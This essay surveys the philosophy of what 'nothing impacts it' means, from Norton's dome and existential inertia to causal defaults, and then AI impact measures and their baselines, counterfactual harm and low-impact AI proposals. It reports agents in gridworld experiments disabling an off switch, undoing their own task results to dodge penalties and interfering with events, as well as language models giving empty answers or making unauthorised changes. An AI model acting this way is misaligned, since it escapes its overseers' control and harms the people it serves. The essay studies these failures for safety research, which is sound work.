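
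Someone could roll a ball up this dome at just the right speed for it to stop at the top. On an ordinary rounded hill, such a ball would keep slowing down and never reach the top, but on this dome it gets there in a finite time. Newton's laws allow any such motion to run in reverse, so a ball can also rest at the top of this dome and then roll down.

The blog Wooster Physicists gives the mathematical reason. An equation of this kind has a solution if it is continuous, and the solution is unique if the equation's first derivatives are continuous too. The square root is continuous, but its slope is infinite at zero, so the solution there may not be unique.

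Some critics say that Newton's three laws incompletely state a theory that physicists always meant to be deterministic. Norton replies that adding "the world is deterministic" as a fourth law would not determine which of the possible motions is the right one. Alexandre Korolev suggested requiring every equation of motion to meet the Lipschitz condition, which limits how sharply the force can change from place to place and guarantees a single solution. But this might rule out too much, because a body that obeys the dome's equation and starts with some outward speed has only one possible motion, even though the equation fails the condition.

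Others say the dome is unphysical. Under quantum mechanics, a ball can't be both exactly at the top and exactly at rest, and a surface that bent even slightly under the ball would lose the shape the example needs. Norton accepts that no such dome can exist, but he built the example to explore Newton's theory, not the actual world.

A subtler objection is that the ball can leave only because the curvature at the top is infinite. If the curvature there were finite, however great, the ball would stay put. Norton answers that new behavior often appears at a limit, and that textbooks often use tables with perfectly sharp edges, which are even less smooth than his dome.

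These replies are convincing about Newton's theory. Anyone who wants evidence about real things should use the tritium atom instead, because tritium exists.

A defender of the standard can still point out that forces do act on the ball, since gravity pulls it down and the dome holds it up. Norton offers another version in which no force acts on the object at rest. A fixed particle attracts others within a distance $L$, with a force of $\sqrt{L-s}$ at distance $s$, and has no effect on them beyond that. A second particle is at rest exactly $L$ away, where the force is zero. After it has moved a distance $r$ towards the first, the force is $\sqrt{r}$, which gives the same equation as the dome. The second particle may therefore start to move at any time, even though nothing was moving and neither particle was acting on the other.

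### Whether things need help to go on existing

Everyone in the dispute over the dome assumes the ball will at least keep existing if nothing acts on it. Some theists deny this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creation and Conservation* describes their view, the conservation thesis, as the claim that created things depend on God's activity to continue existing. Deists disagree because they think God made the world and then left it to run by itself. *The world's continuance* (Beaudoin 2007) contrasts conservation with the view that the fundamental material of the universe has a kind of inertia and continues to exist without help.

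Edward Feser defended conservation in 2017 with an argument based on Aristotle. In this argument, things that can change are partly actual and partly potential, as a cup of tea may be actually hot and potentially cold. Feser claims that a changeable thing's existence is also a potential, which something else must make actual at every moment the thing exists. That cause may itself need a sustaining cause, but he argues that the chain can't be infinite, so it must end in something purely actual, which he identifies as God.

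In *Existential inertia and the Aristotelian proof*, Schmid (2020) rejects the claim that existence needs a cause at every moment. He defends the existential inertia thesis, that concrete objects tend to persist without a sustaining cause, and argues that it is simpler than its rival and explains more. Feser can fairly ask what makes things persist if nothing sustains them. Schmid and Linford (2023) develop several possible explanations and connect the thesis to relativity theory.

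Existential inertia resembles Newton's first law. Aristotle's followers thought that a moving body needed something to keep it moving, and Newton showed that it didn't. But nobody can withdraw God's support from a chair to see whether it vanishes, the way physicists can remove most of the forces on a body to see what it does. Simplicity favours Schmid's view, which needs one fewer cause at every moment, but that won't persuade Feser, who thinks he has proved that the extra cause exists.

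If Feser is right, a created thing that nothing outside acted on wouldn't exist, so it couldn't stay the same. If Schmid is right, it would tend to go on existing, but its properties could still change. Beaudoin's version doesn't even imply that atoms last. When a tritium atom decays, the hydrogen is gone, though whatever it was ultimately made of may remain.

### Lists of disturbances

In everyday life, people who say that nothing impacts a thing rarely mean that it is completely isolated. Someone who says that nothing has happened to a window means that no ball or stone has hit it, although air and light reach it constantly. Maudlin explains that people decide what counts as a disturbance by looking for two kinds of law. Inertial laws describe what a thing does if nothing disturbs it, and laws of deviation describe what can disturb it and how. A window's inertial behaviour is to stay unbroken,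 and a hurled rock can change that while a marshmallow can't.

The list depends on what people count as one thing. In an example from Michael McDermott, you catch a cricket ball that was heading for a brick wall with a window behind it. Most people say you didn't prevent the ball from hitting the window, since the wall would have stopped it anyway. When McDermott asks whether you or the wall prevented it, they change their minds and choose you.

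Maudlin suggests that people first think of the window and wall as a single "protected window", which only something like an artillery shell could threaten. McDermott's question then leads them to think of the window by itself, which the ball did threaten. Everyone agrees throughout about what would have happened if you had missed the ball, so their beliefs about that can't explain why they change their minds.

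A list can be useful, but it guarantees sameness only if it is complete. Maudlin notes that if windows sometimes shattered by themselves, we could no longer be sure that a ball had broken one just because nothing else had hit it. Tritium atoms do change by themselves. If we added "decays" to the list of things that can happen to an atom, a tritium atom would certainly stay tritium as long as nothing on the list occurred. But this would be true by definition, because the list would include the change itself.

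Some worlds have no natural list of disturbances. The mathematician John Conway's Game of Life has a grid of squares, each occupied or empty. Whether a square is occupied at the next step depends on that square and the eight around it. An occupied square with no occupied neighbours becomes empty, while each square in a two-by-two block stays occupied because it has three occupied neighbours. Maudlin points out that these rules don't divide into what a square does by itself and what its neighbours make it do. He thinks the basic laws of physics are probably like this too. If so, lists of disturbances belong to everyday life and to sciences such as biology, and the full cause of any event is everything in its past that could have affected it.

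### Defaults and departures from them

Hitchcock builds a similar distinction into causal models. Each variable has a default value, which we would expect if we knew of no intervening causes, and any other value is deviant. Some states are defaults because they sustain themselves. In everyday biology, for example, people stay alive unless something kills them. A physiologist might treat death as the default, because staying alive takes constant work by the body. The default can also depend on the starting state. In the story of Lazarus, whom Jesus raised from the dead, the default is that Lazarus stays dead, because he has already died.

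Hitchcock adds a rule he calls the Principle of Sufficient Reason. If everything that directly affects a variable has its default value, the variable does too. He doesn't claim that every model obeys it, but he thinks a model that breaks it has left out part of the explanation.

It isn't obvious what the default is for a reservoir whose level is at 100. If we take the river's flow for granted, the level is self-sustaining, and a farmer who diverts the river makes it fall. If the default is that no water arrives, the level would fall, and the river's daily inflow keeps it at 100. The equation for the level is the same in either case.

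Defaults seem necessary because causal models without them represent some very different cases in the same way. Suppose two stones hit a window at the same moment, and either would have broken it alone. Now suppose a bodyguard puts an antidote in a cup of coffee that nobody has poisoned, and the drinker survives. The window breaks if the first stone or the second hits it, and the drinker survives if there is an antidote or no poison. Both conditions hold in each case, so the models have the same form and the same values. But people are much readier to say that each stone helped to break the window than that the antidote helped to save the drinker, probably because the drinker would have survived by default.

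Standard causal models don't distinguish between default states and departures from them. Hall (2007), in *Structural Equations and Causation*, considers this the most philosophically interesting problem with those models, and proposes his own theory. Hitchcock (2009), in a reply with the same main title, gives counterexamples to Hall's theory.

Other philosophers think defaults are unnecessary. Fischer's *Causation and the Problem of Disagreement* describes an argument by Thomas Blanchard and Jonathan Schaffer that we should fix the models instead. For example, we could add a variable for whether the antidote neutralises any poison. There is no poison, so it doesn't, and the model no longer has the same form as the one for the stones. Nappo's *Causal Models and Default* (2016) also opposes adding a normality ranking to causal models. Fischer defends defaults, arguing that they help clarify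 why people disagree about causes.

A more serious objection is that defaults reflect our norms. Suppose a flood comes and the reservoir's operator fails to open the gate. People will say that she caused the damage, but not that a passer-by did, even if he could also have opened it. They expect only her to act. Norms can also conflict. If operators usually sleep through the alarm, her failure is statistically normal but still wrong. *Structural Equations and Beyond* (2013) notes a tension between such accounts and the apparent objectivity of causation.

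Hitchcock accepts that practical interests affect which event people call the cause, but he thinks causation is still objective at the level of the model's equations, which give the result of each possible intervention. This seems right about the flood. The operator's job partly determines whether she "caused" the damage, but it doesn't affect how high the water would have been if she had opened the gate.

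### When an agent does nothing

Someone who says "nothing impacts it" may be promising only that a particular person will leave the thing alone. This is clear when not acting means leaving a gate shut. It is less clear for the driver of a moving car, for whom not acting could mean letting go of the wheel or holding it still. Designers of artificial agents face the same difficulty when their baseline is a world where the agent does nothing.

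A thing can still change when an agent does nothing. If the operator does nothing, a reservoir at 60 still rises to 64, a tritium atom may still decay, and a crew may still come and widen the outlet. By definition, her inaction implies only that no action of hers caused these changes.

Even then, the outcome may depend on her. In one of Hitchcock's cases, an assassin poisons a victim's coffee, and a bodyguard who has an antidote doesn't use it. The victim would have lived if either the assassin hadn't poisoned the coffee or the bodyguard had used the antidote, but most people still feel there is a difference between the two.

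Hitchcock uses defaults to explain the difference. If we say only that the assassin poisoned the victim, who then died, the story is complete, because one departure from a default explains another. If we say only that the bodyguard did nothing and the victim died, the death still needs an explanation, because doing nothing is a default. Hitchcock leaves open whether the bodyguard's inaction is a genuine cause, but someone who wants to prevent deaths needs to know about it either way.

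### What would otherwise have happened

People may also mean that nothing has altered what would otherwise have happened. In this sense, we can sensibly say that a reservoir that rises from 60 to 64 while everyone leaves it alone has changed, but nothing has impacted it. Its course is the same as it would have been, though only by definition. Its mechanisms may also change, since an outlet that was going to wear wider still does.

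This reading can miss events that anyone would call impacts. Suppose an assassin poisons someone's coffee, but if he hadn't, a second assassin would have. Hitchcock uses this case to show that an action can cause a death that would have happened anyway. The first assassin didn't alter whether the victim died, so in that respect he had no impact. We can find an impact by describing the events in more detail, since otherwise a different person would have put the poison in the cup. But at a fine enough level of detail, almost everything anyone does, even breathing, alters something.

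If chance is involved, there may be no fact about what would otherwise have happened. Suppose a technician moves a tritium atom across a laboratory on Monday, and it decays on Tuesday. Nobody can say whether it would have decayed on Tuesday if she had left it where it was. But moving it didn't change its chance of decaying, so we can compare probabilities instead of courses of events. We can't compare probabilities for the ball on the dome because, as Norton notes, Newton's theory gives none for when it will start to move.

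What "otherwise" means also depends on what we imagine removing. The reservoir would have stayed at 100 without the crew, but it would have fallen without the river, whether or not the crew came. Nothing exists outside the whole world to remove, so what would otherwise have happened to it is just what does happen. To make an informative comparison, someone has to pick a part of the world, such as the crew, and say what would have been there instead.

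## Choosing the world against which impact is measured

Researchers who design artificial agents have to make this choice explicitly. They want an agent to do its task without disturbing anything else, for example, to carry a box across a room without breaking a vase. They can easily add a penalty for breaking the vase, but nobody can list everything else the agent should leave alone. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) compares this to the frame problem, in which programmers faced an endless list of things that an action doesn't change.

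An impact measure replaces the list with a single number, which designers subtract from the agent's reward:

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1}).$$

Here $r$ is the reward for the task, $s_{t+1}$ is the state that follows the agent's action, and $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline. The deviation measure $d$ gives the distance between those two states, and $\beta$ sets how much impact matters compared with the task. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate $\beta$ with the vase and an omelette. Walking around the vase takes only a little longer, so a moderate penalty for breaking it is enough to make the agent do so. The agent can't make an omelette without breaking eggs, but it will make one despite the penalty if the reward is large.

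Designers can choose the baseline and the deviation measure separately. For a reservoir, the deviation can be the difference between the actual water level and a baseline level, but the designer still has to choose that baseline.

### Four baselines

Researchers have mainly considered four baselines:

- **Starting state:** the state of the world when the agent began.
- **Never acted:** the state the world would be in now if the agent had chosen the no-op at every step since it began.
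- **Stepwise inaction:** the state the world would be in now if the agent had chosen the no-op instead of its latest action, after doing everything else it actually did.
- **Never switched on:** the way the world would probably be if nobody had managed to switch the agent on.

Suppose an agent takes over the pumps at the original reservoir when the level is 60. On day one it adds 20 units from a nearby lake, and after that it does nothing.

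| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level if the agent never acts | 64 | 67.6 | 70.84 |
| Level if it adds 20 on day one | 84 | 85.6 | 87.04 |
| Gap from the starting state | 24 | 25.6 | 27.04 |
| Gap from the never-acted baseline | 20 | 18 | 16.2 |
| Gap from the stepwise baseline | 20 | 0 | 0 |

If the starting state were the baseline, the agent would be penalized even if it never touched the pumps, because the reservoir refills naturally. The gap between the water level and the baseline would be 4 on day one, 7.6 on day two and eventually 40. The agent could avoid the whole penalty through what researchers call interference. It would release 4 units every day, which would hold the water at 60 and stop a recovery that nobody wanted to stop.

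In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues give an exact test for whether an agent has an incentive to interfere. It has one if, when the task reward is removed and only the impact measure matters, it can do better than by following the baseline policy, which here means doing nothing. With the starting-state baseline, doing nothing incurs a penalty of 22.44 over three days and releasing 4 units a day incurs none, so the incentive exists. With the never-acted baseline, doing nothing incurs no penalty and no policy can do better, so there is no such incentive.

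The never-acted baseline causes a different problem, called offsetting. After the agent adds its 20 units, the gap shrinks by a tenth each day, so the undiscounted penalties add up to 200. But if the agent drains 18 units on day two, the level drops to 67.6, exactly where it would have been anyway, and the total penalty is only the 20 from day one. If the town wanted the extra water and rewarded the agent for delivering it, the agent would collect the reward and then pour most of the water away.

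With the stepwise baseline, the agent is penalized 20 on day one, because the level is 84 and would have been 64 without its latest action. On day two, the comparison starts from 84. The agent does nothing and the level reaches 85.6, which matches the baseline, so there is no further penalty. Draining 18 units would add a penalty of 18, so the agent has no reason to drain them.

### A world where the agent was never switched on

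An agent that does nothing can still affect the world by being there. For example, people who know that a program runs the pumps may stop checking the gauge. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that a world where the agent never acts is therefore slightly different from one where nobody deployed it.

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, measure impact against the world without the AI. They wanted a penalty that would keep even an extremely powerful AI safe when it has a simple goal, such as making paperclips. They compare the probabilities of different futures if the AI is switched on with the probabilities of the same futures if it isn't. There must be some chance that the AI isn't switched on, since a probability conditional on an impossible event is normally undefined.

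They propose sending the signal that switches on the AI along a wire that passes through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. $X$ is the event that the signal gets through, and $\neg X$ the event that it doesn't. The chance of a block can be as small as the designers like, because it cancels out of any probability conditional on $\neg X$. If it is one in a billion, and the chance of a block followed by a flood is one in a hundred billion, then the probability of a flood given $\neg X$ is 1 per cent. The designers can therefore be almost certain of using their AI and still have a baseline.

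One difficulty Armstrong and Levinstein mention is that if the gas blocked the signal, people would probably just try again, so the world meant to lack the AI would soon contain it. They refer to possible ways around this but don't work them out.

Armstrong and Levinstein also note that $\neg X$ can be evidence about other things. Suppose earthquakes disturb the gas. Most worlds where the signal fails might then have had an earthquake, and the AI would be penalised because its own world has fewer collapsed buildings than those worlds. To avoid this, they could ask what would have happened if the signal *had* failed, instead of what is likely if it *did* fail. The two sentences about Oswald and Kennedy differ in the same way. For simplicity, they use ordinary conditional probability.

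### Sushi and vases

Krakovna and colleagues tested the other three baselines in experiments published in 2018 and extended in 2019. They used gridworlds, small grids where an agent moves one square at a time. The agent learned by trial and error over 10,000 attempts and explored less and less until the last 1,000, when it used only what it had learned.

In the Sushi world, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry person, who eats it when it reaches the end. The agent gets 50 points for reaching a goal square, and it can get there just as quickly whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt. In the Vase world, the belt carries a vase that will break if it reaches the end, and the agent gets 50 points for taking it off. It should then leave the vase alone for the rest of the 20 steps.

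Krakovna and colleagues scored behaviour from 0 (undesired) to 1 (desired) and averaged the scores over 20 runs. An agent with no impact penalty scored 0.8 in the Sushi world. With the starting-state baseline, agents scored 0 if the deviation measure counted lost options. Eating a dish rules out any other use of it, so these agents took the dish off the belt before the person could eat it. With the never-acted and stepwise baselines, agents scored close to 1.

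One deviation measure appeared to make the starting-state baseline safe, but only because its penalty had no influence on behaviour. The measure penalised the agent only for being unable to return to the starting state. Returning was impossible whatever the agent did, so the penalty was always at its maximum.

In the Vase world, the starting-state baseline worked well because keeping things as they were meant saving the vase. An agent with no penalty scored 0.98. With the never-acted baseline, five of the eight deviation measures led the agent to take the vase off the belt, collect its points and put it back on the belt to be broken. Two others avoided this because they penalised only irreversible changes, and taking a vase off a belt is reversible. With the stepwise baseline, all eight measures worked.

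The choice of baseline also affected whether agents let people switch them off. In another world, an agent could disable an off switch that would otherwise stop it before it reached its goal. It left the switch alone with the starting-state baseline, but disabled it with the never-acted baseline if the measure penalised only losses of options, because the agent in that baseline has been switched off and has few options to lose. Penalising gains as well as losses stopped the agent from disabling the switch, though it may also discourage useful changes.

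These experiments show that a badly chosen baseline can be worse than no penalty. They are weaker evidence that any particular baseline is safe. Krakovna and colleagues built the worlds to bring out particular faults, gave the agents a perfect model of what would happen after a no-op, and picked each $\beta$ using a score of the designers' true preferences. Designers of a real agent would have neither that model nor that score.

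### Effects that take time

The stepwise baseline did best in these tests, but its simplest form misses delayed effects. Suppose that on day one the agent sets a timer to open the gate on day three and release 30 units. On days one and two, the level is the same as it would have been without the timer. On day three the gate opens whether or not the agent does anything, so the release is part of the baseline and the agent is never penalized for it.

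The usual remedy is an inaction rollout. Designers predict how the world will develop if the agent does nothing after its latest action, and how it would have developed if the agent had done nothing instead of that action. They penalize the agent immediately for the difference between the two futures. The agent would then receive the penalty for the whole release on the day it set the timer. Without discounting, its penalty on day one for adding 20 units to the reservoir would be 200.

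But an agent that has already been penalized for a delayed effect has no reason to prevent it. In an example from the 2020 paper, an agent opens its front door to go to a shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will blow in and knock over a vase. The agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, because the vase will break if the agent does nothing more. After that, the baseline includes the broken vase, so closing the door does not undo the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommended the never-acted baseline, in which the agent is still at home and the vase is intact. With this baseline, the agent has a reason to close the door.

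This recommendation brings offsetting back. Closing the door and draining the reservoir are both offsetting, since each undoes something the agent did earlier. Lindner and colleagues explain why only closing the door is desirable. The agent opened the door only to get to the shop, and the other effects of opening it were no part of the task, whereas the extra water was the task's purpose. A penalty based on the distance between two states can't distinguish these cases, because it contains no information about which changes the designers wanted.

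Krakovna would put that information into the reward. If the town rewards the agent for each day the extra water remains, and not just for delivering it, then the agent loses more reward by draining the reservoir than it avoids in penalties. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore harm caused by the finished task. They add that many tasks have no end point, and that an agent that earns rewards for as long as it runs has a reason to resist being switched off.

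Krakovna has also suggested restarting the never-acted baseline whenever the agent earns a reward. This handles both examples. The water level after delivery becomes the new starting point, so the agent gains nothing by draining the water. The agent that goes shopping earns its reward only at the shop, so it still has a reason to close the door on the way out. The method works only if rewards are rare and mark real achievements. If the agent got a point for every step towards the shop, the baseline would restart just after the agent left the house, with the door already open.

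Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, consider having an agent plan a fixed number of steps at once and compare the result with doing nothing for the same period. The agent would then undo its side effects within that period but leave older changes alone. Naiff and Goel argue that reversing old changes may do severe harm, since people may have made decisions that depend on them. If an agent built a bridge ten years ago and families have since moved to the far side, removing it would bring the world closer to how it would be if the agent had never acted, but would cut those families off. However, some effects will take longer than any period the designers choose.

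### When doing nothing means crashing

The never-acted and stepwise baselines both assume that doing nothing is harmless. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car along a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment would crash the car. The stepwise baseline is therefore always a world in which the car has crashed, so the agent is not penalized for spilling coffee over the seats, which the crash would have done anyway.

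The never-acted baseline avoids this if the car is parked when the agent starts. But as Lindner and colleagues note, an agent may take over from a human driver when the car is already moving, and then the car crashes in the never-acted baseline too.

A better baseline for the car might be to keep following the road. This works, but someone has to know about roads to specify it, and an impact measure was supposed to save designers from describing each task's hazards in detail. Lindner and colleagues regard the design of safe baselines for tasks that need continuous control as an open problem.

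A disagreement about what baselines are for underlies this problem. Lindner and colleagues think a baseline should be a safe policy. In the 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues say it should represent what happens by default, even if that is bad, in order to filter out events the agent didn't cause and give it no reason to interfere with them. Both have a point. If the default is a car crash, penalizing departures from it won't make an agent drive carefully. But if "safe" means that nothing bad happens in the baseline, and the designers would count the loss of the food in the Sushi world as bad, then the food goes uneaten in the baseline and the agent again has a reason to take it away from the person.

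### Whether there is a natural baseline

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, and Krakovna have discussed whether any baseline is the natural one when people talk about impact. They considered the impact another driver has on you. A stepwise baseline compares that driver with one who has fallen asleep at the wheel, so every driver who stays awake has an enormous impact on everyone nearby. Krakovna observed that the never-acted baseline compares the driver with one who never left the garage, which seems more reasonable.

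Shah replied that it isn't clear when the never-acted baseline should start. Researchers who train an agent in a gridworld decide when each attempt begins, but a person's life isn't divided into attempts. He added that if every other driver had stayed in the garage, the roads would always be empty. If we measured impact against that world, we would constantly feel the impact of not being able to drive at 120 miles an hour, which nobody does.

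Shah preferred to measure impact against what a person expected to happen. By that measure, an ordinary driver has no impact on you, but one who swerves into your lane does. Krakovna pointed out that this baseline is also a counterfactual, since it requires a model of how the world would have gone if it had met your expectations. Shah agreed. His point was that baselines are counterfactuals and counterfactuals are hard, so there may be no natural baseline. He also agreed that his own baseline would be hard to code, and he hadn't proposed it as a penalty.

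Shah's baseline describes how impact feels. It would also make a poor penalty, because damage would stop counting once people came to expect it from an agent. But he seems right that no baseline is natural in every case. The driver who never left the garage is a good comparison for someone studying traffic jams, while someone designing an alarm to keep drivers awake has good reason to choose the driver who fell asleep.

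### Harm through inaction

An agent measured against the never-acted or stepwise baseline is never penalized for doing nothing. If it controls the reservoir's gate and leaves it shut during a flood, the town is under water in the baseline too, so the agent's measured impact is zero. Krakovna and colleagues accept this in their 2020 paper, on the grounds that the agent didn't cause the flood.

The never-switched-on baseline can give a different answer. If nobody had managed to switch the agent on, the town would probably have kept its human operator, who would have opened the gate. The flood damage then counts as part of the agent's impact, even though the agent did nothing. This is an advantage of comparing with a world where the agent is absent instead of one where it is present and idle.

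Harm through inaction is easy to find in current systems. *IatroBench* (2026) scored six language models' answers to clinical questions separately for harm by omission and by commission. Average omission scores ranged from 0.79 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 2.28 for Llama 4 Maverick. Commission scores were lower, and below 0.5 for four of the six models. A version of Opus also did the scoring, so Opus's low omission score warrants some caution.

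GPT-5.2 had the lowest commission score, 0.09, but an omission score of 1.13. Its 125 results included 18 empty answers, each counted as a 4 for omission. Without them, its average omission score would have been about 0.65. An empty answer has no impact when measured against a model that says nothing, but these answers got some of the worst omission scores in the test.

### The default action in a definition of harm

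Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, let the baseline vary with the question. They start from a common philosophical account, on which an action harms someone if that person would have been better off without it. They then replace "without it" with a default action, which whoever asks about the harm must specify. Leaving out the background circumstances, the harm done by an action $a$ with outcome $y$ is

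$$h = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\max\{0,\; U(\bar{a}, Y_{\bar{a}}) - U(a, y)\} \,\big|\, a, y\bigr],$$

where $\bar{a}$ is the default action, $Y_{\bar{a}}$ is the outcome it would have had, and $U$ is how well off the person is. The maximum ensures that benefits to some people don't cancel out harm to others.

Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent. Both have a recovery rate of 80 per cent. If the default is no treatment, treatment 1 does no harm, because everyone who dies after it would have died without it. Half of the patients killed by treatment 2 would have lived without it, so its expected harm is 0.1. An agent can subtract some multiple of this harm from its reward, as it would with an impact measure.

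*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a similar idea to agents that make a series of decisions. At each step it compares an action with an alternative that is worse on average and calculates the proportion of people who would still have done better under the alternative. For treatment 2 and no treatment, this harm rate is 10 per cent.

Measuring harm against a default action also allows for harm through inaction. If Alice doesn't give Bob a set of golf clubs, she hasn't harmed him, because not giving people golf clubs is the default. But if she works in a golf shop and Bob has already paid, the default is to hand them over, so she harms him by not doing so. The same applies when an untreated patient dies. If a passer-by could have given treatment 1 but didn't, the default is no treatment and the harm is zero. If a doctor withheld treatment 1 when guidelines required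 it, the default is treatment 1, which saves 60 per cent of those who would otherwise die, so the harm is 0.6.

These answers seem right, but they depend on knowing who had a duty to do what. Norms therefore determine part of the result, as they do with the defaults in causal models. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that no single default suits every case and that their definition doesn't specify which to choose. They compare this to a drug trial, where researchers must choose whether to test a new drug against a placebo or the best existing drug. The comparison is fair, because doctors can't say whether a drug is effective without specifying what they are comparing it with, and they manage well enough despite that.

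However, even the default action doesn't completely determine the baseline, as two cases with the same causal model show. In the first, Alice steals 1 dollar from Bob, which prevents Eve from stealing 2. Bob would have been worse off if Alice had done nothing, but most people think she harmed him. In the second, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who can't save him, shoots him so that he dies painlessly. Bob would again have been worse off if Alice had done nothing, but here Richens and colleagues accept that she didn't harm him.

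To get both answers, they hold Eve's behaviour fixed in the first case and let it change in the second. Bob therefore keeps his 2 dollars in the first baseline and dies under torture in the second. They justify this by saying the cases involve different questions about harm. That may be so, but someone who didn't already know the intuitive answers would have trouble deciding which question to ask.

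*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) measures harm against a default level of well-being instead of a default action. Failing to benefit a person need not harm them, because they may still be at or above that level. The default must still be chosen, however, and the paper concedes that reasonable people can disagree about the right one, for example in cases of euthanasia, and so reach different conclusions about harm.

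### Agreeing on the baseline beforehand

If designers have to choose the baseline, someone could choose one that makes an agent look harmless. Compared with a crash, for example, almost any driving has a low impact. Chen (2026) addresses this in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, which proposes insuring AI agents one action at a time. Before an agent does anything with outside consequences, it pays a toll equal to the risk of that action minus the risk of a safe default. The default for sending an email is to save a draft, and the default for deleting a database table is to record the proposed deletion. The contract fixes these defaults in advance, so the agent's operator can't pick whichever one makes the toll smallest.

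This is a stepwise baseline with a more sensible default than doing nothing, but it has a version of the door problem because Chen's system gives no refund for actions that reduce risk. An agent that has paid the toll for opening a door gains nothing by closing it. The paper proves results about the tolls and leaves experiments to a companion paper.

A designer can also use a baseline to judge an agent without making it part of the agent's reward. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) define baseline value as how good, by the designer's own preferences, the world's course would be if nobody deployed the agent. They give the world a separate set of laws for this case, so they don't need a no-op, and people in the baseline go on working and improving things. In their example, a gridworld where human activity tends to make things better, the baseline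 value is about 7.8, of which about 4.1 comes from the good state the world is already in and 3.7 from the improvements people would go on to make.

An agent whose performance falls below this value has done more harm than good. Marklund and colleagues measure how much more by using a second reference point, the value of a course that has nothing to do with human preferences, which is 0 in the example. An agent that scored 3.9 would have destroyed half of the value people would otherwise have had. This method doesn't reward the agent for staying close to the baseline, so the agent has no incentive to interfere or offset. But the method requires the designer's true preferences, and impact measures were meant to work without them.

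The baseline can also be what the user allowed. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 language models on office tasks where they could change shared records and send messages. It counted a change as collateral damage if the user hadn't authorised it. Collateral damage occurred in 15.2 per cent of 2,211 runs, and in 12.8 per cent of the runs where the agent achieved the user's goal. The test checks every change made during a run as well as the final state, so an invitation sent to the wrong person still counts even if the agent later cancels it.

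## Measuring how far an action moves the world

The water level was easy to compare with a baseline because the reservoir's designer cared about only one number. A whole world contains far more to compare. When an operator opens a gate, she also warms the air a little, shifts the gravel below the dam and delays a cyclist who stops to watch, and each of these changes causes others. Armstrong and Levinstein call this the fundamental challenge for low-impact AI. Everything an agent does or doesn't do physically alters all possible futures, and the differences grow with time. A deviation measure has to specify which changes count, because people don't care if the US president's atoms are slightly to the left of where they would have been, but they care very much if an AI kills everyone.

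Some important differences shouldn't count either. In one of Armstrong and Levinstein's cases, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter eats apricots instead of biscuits and, partly for that reason, votes for Alice instead of Bob. Alice wins because of that vote. Armstrong and Levinstein don't think this makes the breakfast a high-impact action, because many trivial things could have swung such a close election. They therefore compare what someone could have predicted beforehand if the AI were turned on with what they could have predicted if it were off.

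### Comparing forecasts with the AI on and off

As before, $X$ is the event that the AI comes on and $\neg X$ the event that it doesn't. Armstrong and Levinstein's best-known proposal is coarse-graining. The designers describe each world by billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the South Pole at night and the closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. Worlds that agree on all of these facts belong to the same cell, and any other differences between them don't count. If $V_w$ is the list of values in world $w$, the impact is

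$$I = \max_w \bigl|P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X)\bigr|.$$

The AI only estimates how its own presence affects the billions of variables, so nobody has to measure them. The hope is that an AI can't begin to take over the world without disturbing some of them. The designers must leave out any variable tied directly to the AI being on, such as its own electricity use, but they can include the electricity use of a whole county.

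This formula has a serious flaw. It detects an AI that forces the world into one particular cell, but misses one that moves the world to an entirely different set of possible futures without determining which one occurs. Suppose the future is equally likely to fall into any of a million cells with the AI off, and any of a million different cells with the AI on. No future is possible in both cases, yet each cell's probability differs by only one millionth, so the impact is only 0.000001.

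Armstrong and Levinstein mention that softer versions of the formula might work. An obvious candidate is total variation distance, which the simulation lemma also uses. It adds up the differences over all cells and halves the result, so it gives 1 in this example. But it can be large even when every change is trivial. If there are a billion independent variables with bell-shaped distributions, and the AI shifts each average by a ten-thousandth of a standard deviation, the distance is about 0.89.

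Their second proposal asks how much difference it makes to know that the AI was on. Let $\mathcal{U}$ be a large set of utility functions, each of which scores worlds by some standard, and let $\mathcal{F}$ be a large set of other facts. The impact is

$$I = \max_{u \in \mathcal{U},\; \mathcal{S} \subset \mathcal{F}} \bigl|\mathbb{E}(u \mid \mathcal{S}, X) - \mathbb{E}(u \mid \mathcal{S}, \neg X)\bigr|.$$

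If the AI is likely to flood a valley, learning that it was switched on lowers the expected score under any utility function that values the valley. This solves the problem of the million cells, provided that $\mathcal{U}$ includes what people care about. The scores also need a common scale, as respects of similarity did, because multiplying one utility function by a thousand would make it determine the maximum.

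The third proposal is undetectability. If someone lived in nineteenth-century London and no trace of them remains, they probably had very little impact. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an ideal reasoner who looks at a random share $\rho$ of all the evidence available in, say, fifty years. They look for the smallest share at which

$$\mathbb{E}'\!\left[\frac{P(g^{\rho} \mid X, b)}{P(g^{\rho} \mid \neg X, b)}\right] > 10 \quad\text{or}\quad \mathbb{E}'\!\left[\frac{P(g^{\rho} \mid \neg X, b)}{P(g^{\rho} \mid X, b)}\right] > 10,$$

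where $g^{\rho}$ is the sampled evidence, $b$ is background knowledge and $\mathbb{E}'$ is the AI's own expectation. They use this share as the penalty, which has the wrong sign. An AI that left traces everywhere would need only a small share to give it away, so it would get a small penalty. Subtracting the share from 1 fixes this. A deeper problem is that traces are a poor guide to harm. An AI that scratched a mark on every stone in a desert would be easy to detect, while one that secretly caused a single death might not be.

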